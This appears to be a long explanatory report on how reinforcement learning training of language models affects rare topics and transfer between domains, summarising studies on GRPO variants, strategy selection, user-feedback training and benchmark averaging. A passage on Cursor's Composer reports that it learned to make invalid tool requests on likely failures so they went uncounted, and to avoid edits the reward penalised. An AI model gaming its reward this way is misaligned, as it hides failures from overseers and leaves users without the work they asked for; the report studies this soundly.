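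Ramesh and colleagues instead adjust the mix of tasks during training, based on how well the model does on each task and how fast it is improving. They also replace groups that are useless for training with prompts from the same task, which keeps the intended proportions. On nine sets of puzzles, the score on the worst task was 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 higher than with DAPO.

When Ramesh and colleagues' method weighted tasks using only current scores, almost all the weight went to whichever task was worst at the time, and the model barely trained on the others. Giving more priority to the worst task also lowered the average score in the nine-task experiment. They acknowledge that the method addresses only tasks in the training mix. Most rare topics would be outside it.

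### How a shift reaches a new question

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a mathematical account of how a model generalises from its training prompts to others. In their account, the model first picks a strategy, such as algebra or a search through every case, and then carries it out. RL makes strategies that succeed on the training prompts more likely, and part of that change carries over to other prompts.

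Training on one prompt shifts the model's answer to another by an amount that depends on how much the two prompts' features overlap. A prompt's features are the long list of numbers that the model uses to represent it internally. Two prompts overlap if their lists point in similar directions. The overlap is 1 if their features are identical and 0 if their features are at right angles. If the overlap is negative, the shift is reversed.

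Their Theorem 4.1 gives the probability of choosing strategy z on a new prompt x′ after training for a time t. It is proportional to:

π₀(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [ πₜ(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ) ]^c(x′, xᵢ)

The first term is the probability of choosing z on the new prompt before RL. The fraction is how many times more likely z has become on training prompt xᵢ, and its exponent c(x′, xᵢ) is the overlap between the two prompts. ∏ means that these powers are multiplied together over all the training prompts. The last step is to rescale the probabilities so they add up to 100%.

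Suppose a model can either reason from general principles (strategy A) or recall a specific local rule (strategy B). On a training prompt, RL raises the model's use of A from 50% to 90%. On a question about a small island state's fishing law, where only B works, the model starts at 40% A and 60% B. The overlap between the two prompts is 0.5.

On the training prompt, the odds of A against B rose ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1. Raising 9 to the power of 0.5 gives 3, so the odds on the fishing question triple from 2:3 to 2:1. The chance of choosing B falls from 60% to about 33%. If choosing the right strategy always leads to the right answer, the model's success rate falls by the same amount, although training never penalised knowledge of fishing law.

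| Overlap | Chance of A on the new prompt | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 86% | 14% |

With no overlap, the success rate stays at 60%. If A were the right strategy for the fishing question, an overlap of 0.5 would raise success from 40% to about 67%. The same training can therefore help one rare topic and harm another, depending on which strategy each needs. The overlap determines how much of the shift carries over.

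The theorem also shows how popularity could matter. A single training prompt with an overlap of 0.1 reduces B only to 55%. But the effects multiply, so ten such prompts, each with the same shift towards A, reduce B to 14%. Many popular prompts that all favour one strategy could therefore noticeably change answers to a question that only slightly resembles any of them. Adding popular prompts that favour B would counteract this, so a variety of strategies might protect rare topics even if the prompts never mention them.

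If training continues until it settles and the KL penalty is extremely small, the theorem implies that the model will use only the strategies with the greatest total support from the training prompts when it answers the new prompt. The proportions of these strategies relative to each other stay the same as before RL. If none of them works on the new prompt, the success rate falls to zero.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The model chooses from a fixed list of strategies by applying a simple formula to features that don't change during training. The features of different training prompts are orthogonal, although Cheng and colleagues say the analysis extends to prompts whose features are only linearly independent. The model must also be able to separate right from wrong answers on all the training prompts at once, and training must proceed in very small steps.

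Real models break several of these assumptions, since RL can change the features themselves. The theorem also covers only the choice of strategy. To predict correct answers from it, Cheng and colleagues further assume that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new prompt. This leaves out an obvious way training could help, since practice at careful calculation could improve calculations on an obscure subject too.

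Some direct evidence suggests that RL changes a model's choice of strategy. Cheng and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after RL on maths. Each version answered 240 questions in maths, science and programming 16 times. Another language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped similar strategies. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78).

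One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that were at least a certain number of positions apart. Before RL, eight of the 16 answers used binary search, a fast way of finding a value in a sorted list. Six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 used binary search.

After RL, about 12.7% of answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But most of these strategies may not have been new to the model. If the original model used a strategy 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance of not seeing it in 16 answers.

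Losing a strategy can make a model worse even at problems in the subject it was trained on. On one problem from a programming contest, the original model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts. One of its correct programs sorted the numbers first, which made it fast enough for long lists. After RL on maths and code, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program was too slow. On another problem, the same training raised the number of successes from 0 to 74. The theorem allows both outcomes, but Cheng and colleagues didn't predict which problem would improve and which would get worse.

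Habits can spread in a similar way. In one test, the model had to request five facts about axolotls from a software tool. The original model made the correct request and stopped. After RL on maths, it made the same request but then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request. It therefore failed the test, although it hadn't lost any knowledge of axolotls.

Across whole benchmarks, the effects outside maths varied with the test and the starting model, which fits the theory but is a weak test of it. A stronger test would measure the overlap between popular and rare prompts before RL and use it to predict which rare topics would change. The overlap might not follow subject boundaries, since a question about fishing law could have more in common with one about tax than with one about fish.

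### Answers the model almost never produces

Both the theorem and group scoring start from what the model already does. If a strategy has almost no chance of appearing, RL has very little to reinforce. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how pretraining provides this starting point. The paper uses "coverage" to mean whether the model gives good answers enough probability to appear within a certain number of attempts, which is close to sampling coverage.

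Coverage can be measured as the chance that a response drawn from the training data's distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than in that distribution. A lower figure means better coverage. If a good answer has a 10% chance in the distribution and a 0.01% chance under the model, it is 1,000 times less likely under the model, which would probably not produce it in 100 attempts.

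Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N (sampling N answers and keeping the best one) to work. They also show that training a model to predict the next piece of text tends to produce good coverage of whatever the pretraining data covers well. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

Training data can miss rare topics entirely. If something occurs once in 10,000 examples on average, a training set of 10,000 examples has about a 37% chance of not including it. In that case, a very simple model that only copied the observed frequencies would give it a probability of zero and never produce it. Language models also learn from related text, so they wouldn't usually give it exactly zero, but the probability could still be too low for it to appear during RL.

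Clay and colleagues tested this by changing how often models produced a target answer before RL. Besides the film quotation, they used one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition. They compared a reward given only for complete success with one that gave partial credit.

| Model and target | Before RL | After RL, complete success only | After RL, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
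| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

For the AIME problem, another language model checked which of five steps each attempt completed and gave more credit for later ones. An answer of 118 earned 0.6 because it showed that the model being trained had done nearly everything right but counted one solution twice. The correct answer, 117, earned 1. With this partial credit, the model could build on incomplete attempts, and it combined steps differently from the reference solution.

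Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that had negligible probability in the original model. Their figures support this when the initial probability is low, but not when it is zero. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before RL, and partial credit didn't help. Clay and colleagues also deliberately trained the model away from the correct solution to the AIME problem. Partial credit then raised its average reward to about 0.6 as it learned some of the steps, but it never produced a correct answer.

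Showing the model examples first worked much better. After supervised fine-tuning that included the quotation, Qwen3-8B produced it 42.8% of the time, and RL then raised this to 100% even without partial credit. Razin and colleagues found a similar effect on more ordinary text tasks. For some datasets, fine-tuning on examples for 1% of the prompts let RL reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on examples for all of them. For a rare topic, a few good examples before RL may be more useful than many extra RL prompts.

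Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 using random scores. Training on maths prompts alone mainly harmed its maths, and its score on an instruction-following test fell only from about 79% to 77%. Training on a mix of maths, code and instruction-following prompts harmed performance on everything tested, and the probabilities of the model's original answers fell just as much for prompts outside the training set as for those in it.

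Clay and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of behaviour that random scores reinforce. A model trained on a narrow set mostly repeats its existing habits and becomes more certain of them, whether they are right or wrong. On a broad set, random scores encourage many kinds of responses to many kinds of prompts, and the model loses what it had learned. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved at maths after training with random scores on the narrow set, probably because it already had good habits in maths. With 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, it barely improved on one maths test and got worse on another.

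The scores in these runs contained no information. Useful scores on varied prompts would reinforce good answers in more subjects, so these results aren't a reason to avoid broad prompts. But a reward model that can't judge obscure subjects might score answers about them almost at random. Adding rare topics to the prompts without a reliable way to grade them could then do harm, perhaps well beyond those topics.

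The experiments on partial credit are even further from ordinary training. They use one quotation and one maths problem, while a subject like Welsh history has thousands of separate facts. Knowing one date doesn't help a model guess another in the way that knowing the first half of a maths solution helps it find the second. Someone also had to specify which steps earned partial credit, and for many rare subjects that would take an expert. Because Clay and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same target, the results don't show whether it improved on any other question.

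## What happens when a model is trained directly on user conversations?

In published experiments, models trained on real users' requests usually get much better at chat, and their scores on general-knowledge tests change little. This is some evidence against the idea that training on popular requests damages everything else. The evidence is weaker for rare topics, because only one of the main studies tested little-known facts, and it reported a single average.

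Most of these experiments use WildChat, a dataset of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT that also supplied some of Olmo 3's prompts. Some of the experiments use only the users' requests, while others also try to learn from how users reacted to the answers.

### Learning from what users say next

Conversation logs have no scores, so researchers have to infer from a user's next message whether the last answer was good. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% expressed no opinion of the answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a broader definition of feedback that includes refining the original request, and found feedback in about 36% of follow-up messages.

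This kind of feedback probably works less well for rare topics. A user can easily see that an email is too long or that a program doesn't run, but someone who asks about a small island state's fishing law usually doesn't already know the answer. Users may therefore correct a smaller share of the wrong answers they get on obscure subjects, and they also ask fewer questions about them.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn follow-up messages into a training signal without using a reward model. Their method calculates the probability that the model gives to each word of an answer, once from the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. The signal for each word is:

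log [ probability with the follow-up / probability without it ]

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. If adding the complaint to the model's context cuts the probability of the word "water" from 40% to 10%, the signal is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely in such answers. If the user changes the subject instead, the probability barely changes and the signal is close to zero.

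The method depends on the model being able to use the correction. If a user objects that an answer describes an old version of a law, and the model has never learned the new version, the objection can make the wrong words less likely but can't supply the right ones.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations in which users showed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. They also trained one of the models on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

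| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | Arena-Hard (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
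| Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning, selected | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B after preference training, selected | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, the models improved "without regressing other capabilities". This was true of three of the four models trained on the selected conversations. The exception, Qwen3-4B, lost 1.2 points on maths and coding, and Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 points on the same tests when trained on random conversations. The random sample is closer to ordinary traffic, so it better tests the concern about popular queries, and both gains and losses from it were small. MMLU-Pro scores changed by less than one point throughout, but that exam covers established academic subjects, and none of the tests measured rare topics.

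The same conversations did much more harm under a different training method. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbots' answers in WildFeedback, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. Some of those answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had often complained about them. So a loss after training on popular requests can come from the quality of the answers rather than the topics people asked about.

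Jin and colleagues also used follow-up messages, but they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct use them to rewrite its unsatisfactory answers. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer each rewrite to the original. In a second method, they wrote a short profile of each user from past conversations. The model produced 64 answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best and worst for a user with that profile.

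On later conversations from WildChat users, an AI judge preferred the original model's answers to ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time. That rose to 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training on profiles. Ten human participants chose the model trained on rewrites over the original in 72.6% of comparisons, and the model trained on profiles over the original in 74.0%.

The profiles helped little on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test that isn't tailored to particular users. The model trained with them scored 77.9%, up from 20.9%, but a model trained on the same prompts with an ordinary reward model scored 77.0%.

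Jin and colleagues also trained a model on 10,000 simulated conversations, instead of WildChat, in which a made-up user pointed out errors in maths solutions. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, and on one of them, MMLU-Pro, it rose from 44.9% to 50.1%. They report no knowledge test for the models trained on real conversations, so we can't tell from their results whether that training helped or harmed knowledge of common or rare topics.

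Jin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found that models do better when their training data comes from more users. In Jin and colleagues' test, a model trained on conversations from 1,268 people did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from just 10. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on WildChat, and those trained on data from ten times as many users did better for the same amount of data. More users presumably bring more subjects and more varied tastes, but neither experiment separates the effects of the two.

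In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to stop a model from carrying habits over to requests where they don't belong. A user might correct a fact in an explanation and also ask for a cooking analogy. The correction should apply whenever someone asks that question, but a model that learned to put cooking analogies into every explanation would get worse. Li and colleagues therefore train one small add-on to change the model's default behaviour and another to decide when an optional preference applies.

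### The study that tested little-known facts

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used about 7,500 WildChat prompts and ignored the users' reactions. They trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason at length before answering, and a reward model scored the final answers. Before this, they gave most of the models supervised fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

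One of their tests is PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions on both famous and little-known subjects. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at each stage:

| Stage | Average of three chat tests | PopQA | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1 | 36.4% | 70.0% | 75.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19.4 | 32.5% | 70.6% | 72.3% |
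| After RL | 44.0 | 34.0% | 70.0% | 57.1% |

The final model scored 2.4 points lower on PopQA than the original, but the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, and RL recovered part of it.

The other models mostly followed the same pattern. With GRPO, the method used for the main results, PopQA scores rose during RL in six of eight comparisons, and the largest fall was 1.9 points. With PPO, an older RL method, they rose in all eight. Training on general user prompts therefore usually didn't lower these models' average PopQA scores.

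Chat scores rose much more than PopQA scores, but the two scales aren't comparable, so the gap doesn't establish that RL improved popular requests and left rare topics where they were. PopQA counts right answers, while the chat tests use an AI judge, which may reward better style as well as better content. We also can't tell how much room PopQA scores had to rise.

RL did badly damage the model's ability to follow simple instructions, such as not using commas. Its score on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell by 15 points during RL. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has trouble judging whether an answer obeyed that kind of instruction. Ordinary requests often limit wording or length, so the loss had little to do with how rare such instructions are.

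Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their models with ones trained only on maths. The fairest comparison is between two models that went straight from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B to RL. On WildBench, a chat test scored from −100 to 100, the model trained on WildChat scored 22.2 and the maths model 4.9. On AlpacaEval 2.0 they scored 54.0 and 35.4, but on creative writing they were almost equal, at 54.0 and 53.2. Leaving chat prompts out of training therefore seems to limit improvement at chat, though the two models were also trained with different kinds of reward. Bhaskar and colleagues report no PopQA scores for the maths models, so we can't tell which training is better for obscure facts.

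### Changing the mix of prompts

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran RL on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from two other sources in place of WildChat. One was UltraFeedback, a public dataset often used for preference training. The other was a random sample of Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data, which contains many maths problems and attempts to get round safety rules. Each of these runs comes close to the second run needed to isolate the effect of popularity.

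| Prompts used for RL | Average of three chat tests | PopQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 11.5 | 30.5% | 61.1% |
| WildChat | 35.4 | 30.3% | 61.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 33.3% | 50.7% |
| Tülu 3 sample | 25.5 | 31.0% | 59.5% |

The choice of prompts seems to matter, but these results don't show that popular prompts are especially bad for knowledge of obscure facts. WildChat gave the best chat score and the lowest PopQA score of the three, as we would expect if they were, but it also gave the best MMLU-Redux score. UltraFeedback's gain on PopQA came with a loss of more than 10 points on MMLU-Redux. Changing the reward model while keeping the WildChat prompts affected the PopQA score about as much as changing the prompts did, moving it to 32.6% with one alternative and 33.7% with another.

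In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) varied the share of popular prompts more directly. They took these prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. The rest covered instruction-following, other languages, maths and code.

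| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from the same website, and the win rate is against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's win rate more than doubled, while its general-knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena-style requests. But the knowledge scores don't fall steadily as the share of Arena data rises. The model trained on 70% Arena data scored higher than the one trained on 30%, and with only one training run for each mix, the differences might be noise.

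This was supervised training, so it can't show what RL would do with the same prompts. It does show that a model can improve a great deal on requests like its training data without improving on a broad exam, and RL could plausibly produce the same pattern. The small loss on MMLU is weaker evidence about RL, because such losses can depend on the training method. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B, imitation lowered the score on a knowledge test by 6.9 points, while learning from follow-up messages in the same conversations lowered it by 0.1.

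Arena prompts are also repetitive and uneven. Singh and colleagues found that removing exact and near duplicates from the requests they received cut the number by about 20% on average. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word. In a published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* but none mentioned the medieval poet Chaucer. A model could therefore do very well on a test built from these prompts and still do very badly on medieval poetry.

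### When users' behaviour is the reward

Companies with their own products can also learn from what users do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta that used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can add to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then used it in RL alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety.

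They tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users. A version that gave the heart reward a small weight got 9.7% more hearts than one trained without it, and a version with three times that weight got 28% more. Hearts are so rare that the larger gain means only about 280 extra per million answers. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. The version with the larger weight also began to say goodbye in the middle of conversations, because users often give a heart to a friendly farewell.

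Han and colleagues found that, among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which were also the uses most associated with hearts in the training data. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that models improve most where reward is most common. But a warmer tone would earn more hearts in emotional conversations anyway, and more hearts don't mean more competent answers. Han and colleagues also found that the heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

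But a very small amount of feedback can have a large effect. In the WildChat data, users sometimes complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints, in a dataset of roughly 186,000. The corrections raised the accuracy of the smaller of their two reward models from 28.5% to 90.4% on a test of whether it preferred proper refusals, but made it less accurate at recognising when a safe request deserved a normal answer. So a model's performance on a rare subject can depend heavily on how well a developer labels the few examples of it.

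Peng and colleagues then used one of their reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts from a public dataset. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 33.1% to 41.3%, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 48.0% to 48.9%. WildChat users supplied the judgements but not the prompts, and again none of the tests focused on rare topics.

Cursor uses its customers' behaviour more directly. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain with a simplified example, the reward might be 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

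0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Suggesting something therefore raises the expected reward only when p is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. With an unusual programming language, a model trained this way might make fewer suggestions. That is better than making wrong ones, but an acceptance rate wouldn't show how often users got no suggestion.

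Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use of its Composer model, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, after testing whether it has become worse. This process is separate from the training on simulated common tasks that Cursor used for Composer 2. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster.

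Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply.

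Both tricks would be most useful on tasks the model does badly. If Composer is weaker on unusual programming languages or private company tools, the tricks would have appeared most often there, and customers with those needs would have suffered more than the average suggests. Jackson and colleagues don't report where the tricks appeared.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work whose coding patterns "differ from the general distribution". These customers might benefit less from training on all users' traffic, but Cursor does not say how much worse the general model is for them. Training on one organisation's use would make its unusual requests common in the training data. That could work for a company with thousands of programmers, but there would still be very little feedback on a subject that only a few people ask about once each.

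### None of the five main studies separates common topics from rare ones

None of the main experiments here (by Kleine Buening and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Cursor's Composer team) broke down its results by how common the topic was. Only Bhaskar and colleagues included a test of little-known facts. Han and colleagues separated kinds of use, but they looked only at the ten most common and counted heart reactions.

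Tests drawn from user traffic are particularly unlikely to reveal a weakness on rare topics. Jin and colleagues tested their models on five conversations from each of 100 users. If a subject comes up in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 500 conversations has about a 0.5% chance of including it. A model could get every question on that subject wrong without affecting its score.

PopQA is better suited to the question, but its average can hide opposite changes. In Bhaskar and colleagues' main example, RL raised the score from 32.5% to 34.0%. The model might have improved by 1.5 points on famous and obscure subjects alike, or it might have gained 5 points on the more famous half and lost 2 on the more obscure half. Scoring the two halves separately would show which happened.

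## Do gains in one domain carry over to others, or cost them?

Training a language model with RL on one domain, such as maths, sometimes raises its scores in other domains by 10 points and sometimes lowers them by nearly as much. Some of the disagreement between studies is real, because the effect depends on the starting model and on which other domain researchers test. But a good deal of it comes from how the tests score answers and how researchers average the results.

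### Eighteen models and a misleading average

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models that had gone through RL with the models they started from. It used 16 tests of maths, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others.

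Results varied widely across the 18 models. Only 10 improved in their own domain, and six improved outside it. The median loss outside their domain was about 2.5 points, but three models lost more than 20.

Training on maths seemed to improve programming, and vice versa. Models trained only on maths gained 2.18 points in maths and 4.77 in programming, and those trained only on programming gained 9.49 points in programming and 15.44 in maths. But models trained on either or both lost 0.27 points on the knowledge tests.

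The most extreme case is the 7-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, which gained 30.12 points in programming and lost 23.31 points elsewhere. (Another table in the paper gives the loss as 38.80.) Yet this model improved on six of the nine tests outside programming:

| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 11.4% | 80.1% |
| Checking claims against tables (TabFact) | 22.8% | 76.1% |
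| Competition maths (AMC 2023) | 14.1% | 36.9% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 49.6% | 66.2% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 23.3% | 39.5% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 62.2% | 59.2% |
| Finance (FinBench) | 58.0% | 50.4% |
| Law (LegalBench) | 61.7% | 17.5% |

Hu and colleagues give more weight to tests with more questions, so the drop on LegalBench outweighed all the gains. If every test counted equally, the model's average score outside programming would have risen by about 14 points.

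The starting model's scores are also suspiciously low. In TabFact, a model judges whether a table supports a statement, so guessing should be right about half the time. The starting model scored 22.8%, probably because it wasn't answering in the required format. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 4.3% to 64.7% on TabFact, and its average score outside programming rose by 24.34 points. The same training approach therefore produced one of the largest losses in the study and the largest gain, and both starting models seem to have had trouble with answer format.

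Format problems can also look like forgetting. Skywork-o1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on maths and programming, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact. A model that had only lost knowledge could still guess and be right about half the time, so the drop probably came largely from answers in an unusable format. Such answers still fail the user, but they are weak evidence that the model has forgotten the subject, and a developer could probably fix them much more easily than lost knowledge.

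Some of the comparisons also seem to include the effects of training other than RL. Hu and colleagues report that models trained on knowledge-intensive data gained 21.40 points in maths, but the two finance models each got worse on three of the four maths tests. The gain probably comes partly from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, whose RL they list as instruction-following. It scored 56.2% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, while the model they compared it with scored 2.9%. Such a large difference probably reflects other training between the two versions.

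### Training three copies of one model

To avoid these differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with the same RL method and settings. Each copy made one pass through 40,000 problems in maths, programming or knowledge-intensive reasoning. With every test given equal weight, the average scores changed by these amounts:

| Training problems | Maths tests | Programming tests | Knowledge tests |
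|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Programming | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The result for knowledge is the most relevant to rare topics. The copy trained on knowledge problems got worse at the knowledge tests, even though its average reward rose by 71% during training. Its score on the finance test fell from 52.0% to 41.4%. The model had practised plenty of questions from many subjects outside maths and programming, but that practice didn't carry over to these tests. Some of the rise in reward may have come from learning to match the exact wording of the reference answers.

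Fino1-8B, one of the finance models in the larger comparison, shows a similar pattern. After training, its score fell from 61.1% to 28.7% on the law test, from 32.6% to 12.8% on PubMedQA, and even on finance, from 31.6% to 27.7%. So a developer who adds prompts on one specialist subject can't assume that related subjects will improve.

Scores can also move in opposite directions within a domain. The copy trained on programming rose from 11.2% to 25.3% on BigCodeBench, which tests practical coding tasks, but fell from 65.2% to 53.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

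Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It gained 6.47 points in maths and 1.41 elsewhere, whereas the DeepSeek model had gained 3.13 in maths and lost 1.81 elsewhere. In both models, the change in maths exceeded the change elsewhere by about five points, which they take as a sign that RL itself limits transfer. But the two cases differ for someone asking about a subject outside the training set, because RL made the DeepSeek model worse on average outside maths and the Llama model slightly better.

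### Why another study found much more transfer

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion about RL. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, on maths alone, one with RL and the other with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Before | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning |
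|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Health-care exams (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Spotting made-up answers (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

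They summarise such results with a transferability index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the original score to get a relative gain. They average these gains within a group of tests, then compare the result with the average for maths:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group / average relative gain in maths)

An index of 0 means no net transfer, and 100 means that the other tests improved by the same proportion as the maths tests. The RL copy had an index of 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning. The supervised copy had 68.6 and −41.2.

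But because the index uses relative gains, it depends heavily on tests where the model had low starting scores. The rise on ACPBench from 10.7% to 65.4% counts as a gain of 511%, while the rise on HeadQA counts as 7%. The RL copy's index for other reasoning would be only about 15 without ACPBench, and its index for tasks that need little reasoning would fall from 29 to about 5 without CoQA.

The starting score on ACPBench may also be too low. When Cheng and colleagues tested the same pretrained model, it scored 54.3%. If that score is closer to the model's real ability, most of the apparent improvement in planning came from learning to answer in a format the first test could score.

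Another problem is that dividing by the gain in maths can inflate the index when that gain is small. Huan and colleagues trained another supervised copy on solutions written without extended reasoning. Its average maths score rose by only 4.6 points, from 27.7% to 32.3%, which led to an index of 741.5 for other reasoning.

Still, the RL copy improved on all eight tests outside maths. The index exaggerates the amount of transfer, but the training doesn't seem to have hurt this model's performance much on any of them.

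### The same maths problems affect two models differently

Cheng and colleagues used the same collection of maths problems to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been through post-training. On eight of the 14 tests outside maths, the two models moved in opposite directions. These are some of the results:

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
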